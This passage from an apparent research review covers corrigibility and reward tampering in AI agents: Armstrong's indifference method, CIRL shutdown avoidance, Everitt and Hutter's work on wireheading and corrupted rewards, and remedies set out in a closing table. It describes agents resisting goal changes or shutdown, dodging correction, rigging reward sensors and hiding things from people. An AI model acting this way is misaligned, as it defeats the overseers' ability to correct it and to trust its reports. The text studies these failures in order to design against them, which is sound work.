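Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic shortcut that adjusts the goal after each action so that the expected goal is the same as under the default. Suppose one action makes R the goal, while another lets a coin toss choose between R and R′. If the first action is the default, the two possible goals after the toss become 1.5R − 0.5R′ and 0.5R + 0.5R′. These average to R, so the process is unriggable, but nobody proposed either one as a goal.

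### Making the agent indifferent to a change of goal

Armstrong's value-change indifference lets the goal change and compensates the agent for the difference. Suppose an agent that maximises u receives a signal to maximise v instead. Its score becomes

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C.

Here u→v means the signal gets through, and u→u means a rare chance event permanently blocks it. C is a constant left over from earlier changes. The first compensating term subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under its new goal, and the second adds what it would have expected to achieve under the old one.

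Suppose an agent values only deaths and can cause three, but a signal would switch its goal to cake, and it can bake only one. If it were scored by whichever goal it ended up with, it would give up as much as 2 to block the signal. With compensation, switching is worth 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, the same as not switching. If the new goal were worth 10, switching would still be worth 10 − 10 + 3 = 3, so the agent would have no reason to encourage the change either. Armstrong proves that the agent maximises its old goal, u, until the change and its new goal, v, afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. After the switch, the compensating terms are fixed, so the agent can raise its score only by pursuing v.

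Compensation calculated too late can leave an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which an agent that is shut down receives the reward it expected when it reached the shutdown button. If that reward is 5 and a route that avoids the button is worth 8, the agent avoids the button. The paper suggests instead giving the agent what it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown, which is 8 here.

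One drawback of indifference is that the agent won't give up anything to learn its goal, just as it won't give up anything to avoid learning it. A truthful answer improves the traveller's booking by 3 points, but an indifferent booking agent would not ask if asking took any effort. (This example is an inference from Armstrong's theorem.) Armstrong says a designer could add a preference for learning and estimate how much it weakens the agent's indifference.

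The agent also has no reason to preserve the mechanism that changes its values. Armstrong cites Soares and colleagues' concern that the agent might neglect this mechanism or build other agents without it. In the version with an off button, the agent might dismantle the button for raw materials.

Finally, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a slight gain now. The formula subtracts whatever the agent expects to achieve under v, so before the switch it loses nothing by ruining its prospects under v. If the booking agent pursues speed today and knows it will pursue savings tomorrow, it will spend the traveller's whole budget to save her a minute. Armstrong says indifference requires this willingness, but accepts that it may be undesirable.

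Everitt and colleagues describe a simpler design with a similar effect. In their example, an agent moves around a grid where it should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A person corrects the mistake if the agent walks past them. If the agent judges the future by its present reward function and foresees that the correction will change what it does, it avoids the person and collects rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it walks past the person, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

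But this agent can't prepare for corrections it knows are coming. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent knows that people disapprove of stealing, but its reward function doesn't yet reflect this. It steals anyway and stops only after people correct it. This kind of agent also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents or intruders.

### Permitting only actions that leave expected beliefs unchanged

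Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict what the agent may do. Their agent treats each reward it observes as evidence about the true utility function u. It has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s. C(u) is its probability for each utility function, which implies a probability C(r | s) for each reward if its sensors are honest. An action preserves consistency if, for every reward r and every state s it might lead to,

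B(r | s) = C(r | s).

Suppose a chess agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. Continuing to play is worth 0 either way. Without the rule, the agent would lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. That reward would convince it that losing was the right goal, so it would score itself 1. The rule forbids this action because B makes a reward of 1 certain, while C gives it only a one-third chance. Losing without touching the sensor is worth −1/3, so the agent keeps playing.

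Everitt and Hutter prove that permitted actions satisfy conservation of expected ethics. If B and C agree, they cancel when we average the agent's later belief over the possible rewards:

Σ over r of B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σ over r of C(u) C(r | s, u) = C(u).

The value of a permitted action a therefore reduces to

V(a) = Σ over s and u of B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, because the rule fixes only the average of its possible later beliefs. Designers don't have to list every form of tampering in advance. In a toy test with 20 states and ten utility functions, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state that inflated its reward. Under most settings, the rule left the constrained agent only honest states to choose from.

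The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensors are accurate, and that the rule allows at least one action. To show that the agent also learns the right goal, Everitt and Hutter assume that its sensors go wrong only if the agent deliberately interferes with them.

The assumption that B and C agree is demanding. In Cake or Death, the agent is certain that it would hear "cake", but it gives cake and death even odds. Asking would raise its expected probability for cake from 0.5 to 1, so a rule against changing expected beliefs would forbid asking. The agent would remain free to cause three deaths. (This application is an inference.)

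In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that there may be no policy that passes such a test, for example when the agent can perfectly predict what it will believe about its goal. They suggest comparing the agent's expected belief with the one it would reach under a default policy, so the designer again has to find a good default. They add that the test requires every component to reason as a Bayesian, and that it may be no easier to build than a single Bayesian agent.

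### Getting evidence the agent can trust

Removing the motive to corrupt evidence doesn't make corrupted evidence informative. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that an agent can't learn its true reward function if it makes no assumptions about how its observations might be corrupted. Corruption can make any true reward function R with values from 0 to 1 produce the same observations as its opposite, 1 − R, and a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. In the worst case, every policy therefore falls short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst policy does.

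For example, a household robot might receive the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Without further information, it can't tell which rewards are false, the one in the shower or the ones it gets elsewhere.

The 2018 report recommends giving the agent feedback about situations other than its current one, so that it can check one source against another. For example, a traveller could describe a good trip before the agent books anything, and the agent could compare her description with her later rating. Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich such feedback must be.

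### Remedies tried on people

Experiments on people have tested simpler remedies, and some have a counterpart in a learner. (The counterparts are inferences.)

Providing information by default almost eliminated ignorance in the 2014 experiment that Grossman and Hua describe. In Serra-Garcia and Szech's experiment, charging people even 10 cents to stay ignorant reduced it. But some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money, as in the Malawi study of HIV results.

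A designer can also put evidence about the goal directly into an agent's input. This should help if the agent simply overlooks evidence, like the agents in the SEAM tests that left a crucial email unopened. But it doesn't prevent distortion. Howe and Carroll's models were given the principles and still reinterpreted them.

A stricter remedy is to remove the option not to know. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, dictators facing a conflict of interests chose fairly twice as often when they could not avoid knowing about it. But in Huck and colleagues' typing experiment, people who had to learn their pay rate first solved 16% fewer strings than people who had to wait to learn it. An agent that stays ignorant to control its own later choices could also do worse if a designer forced it to learn the information.

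In Grossman and van der Weele's first experiment, some dictators had to state their choice for each version of the game before they could look, and this commitment reduced avoidance by about half. A designer could similarly require the booking agent to submit a booking for each possible answer before it hears the real one. An agent that judges its acts by its later beliefs would submit the flight for "speed" and the coach for "cost". The naive agent would submit the train for both, because the train is best by its present belief. The designer could then see the fault before the agent could avoid the question.

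Rewards for accuracy can reduce distortion, as they did in Zimmermann's experiment when he announced them in advance. A designer could reward an agent for predicting what a person wants, but if the predictions are scored against the traveller's answer on a form, the agent can raise its score by ticking the answer it predicts. The designer should instead score them against goals that the agent can't affect, such as ones assigned to test users. Even then, a reward for accuracy makes the agent's reward depend on its beliefs, and may lead it to ask more questions than the answers are worth.

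### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Sign | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief is rewarding in itself | Gives up reward to hear or avoid an answer it can't use | Remove the belief from the payoff | The designer can't use such rewards to encourage caution or curiosity |
| The agent can predict how its goal will change | Its expected later belief differs from its present one | Counterfactual learning, or a rule against actions that change expected beliefs | Needs a sound default and may ignore real corrections; the rule may forbid asking |
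| Present values judge later acts | Looks up facts but avoids questions about its goal | Judge later acts by later values, or make the agent indifferent to the change | The first leaves predictable changes as a problem; the second removes any wish to learn the goal |
| Later selves have different preferences | Stops avoiding information once it can bind itself | Commitment to a plan for each possible answer | The plan may not suit unforeseen events |
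| The agent distorts evidence | Its errors favour the easier goal | Accuracy rewards and independent feedback | Needs cases with known goals, and may cause excessive questioning |
| The agent mistakes its influence for evidence | Its average belief depends on how it asks | Record its actions and model their effects | Needs logs and randomised trials |
| The agent overlooks evidence | Skips free evidence until someone points it out | Supply the evidence by default | Doesn't prevent distortion |
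| The agent hides things from people | Interferes even though it could simply tell them | Open communication in both directions, and check whether hiding helps them | Takes people's time and attention |
| The agent changes what people want | Approval rises, though people would have objected beforehand | Limit which kinds of influence it may use | Requires contested judgments, and may permit only inaction |
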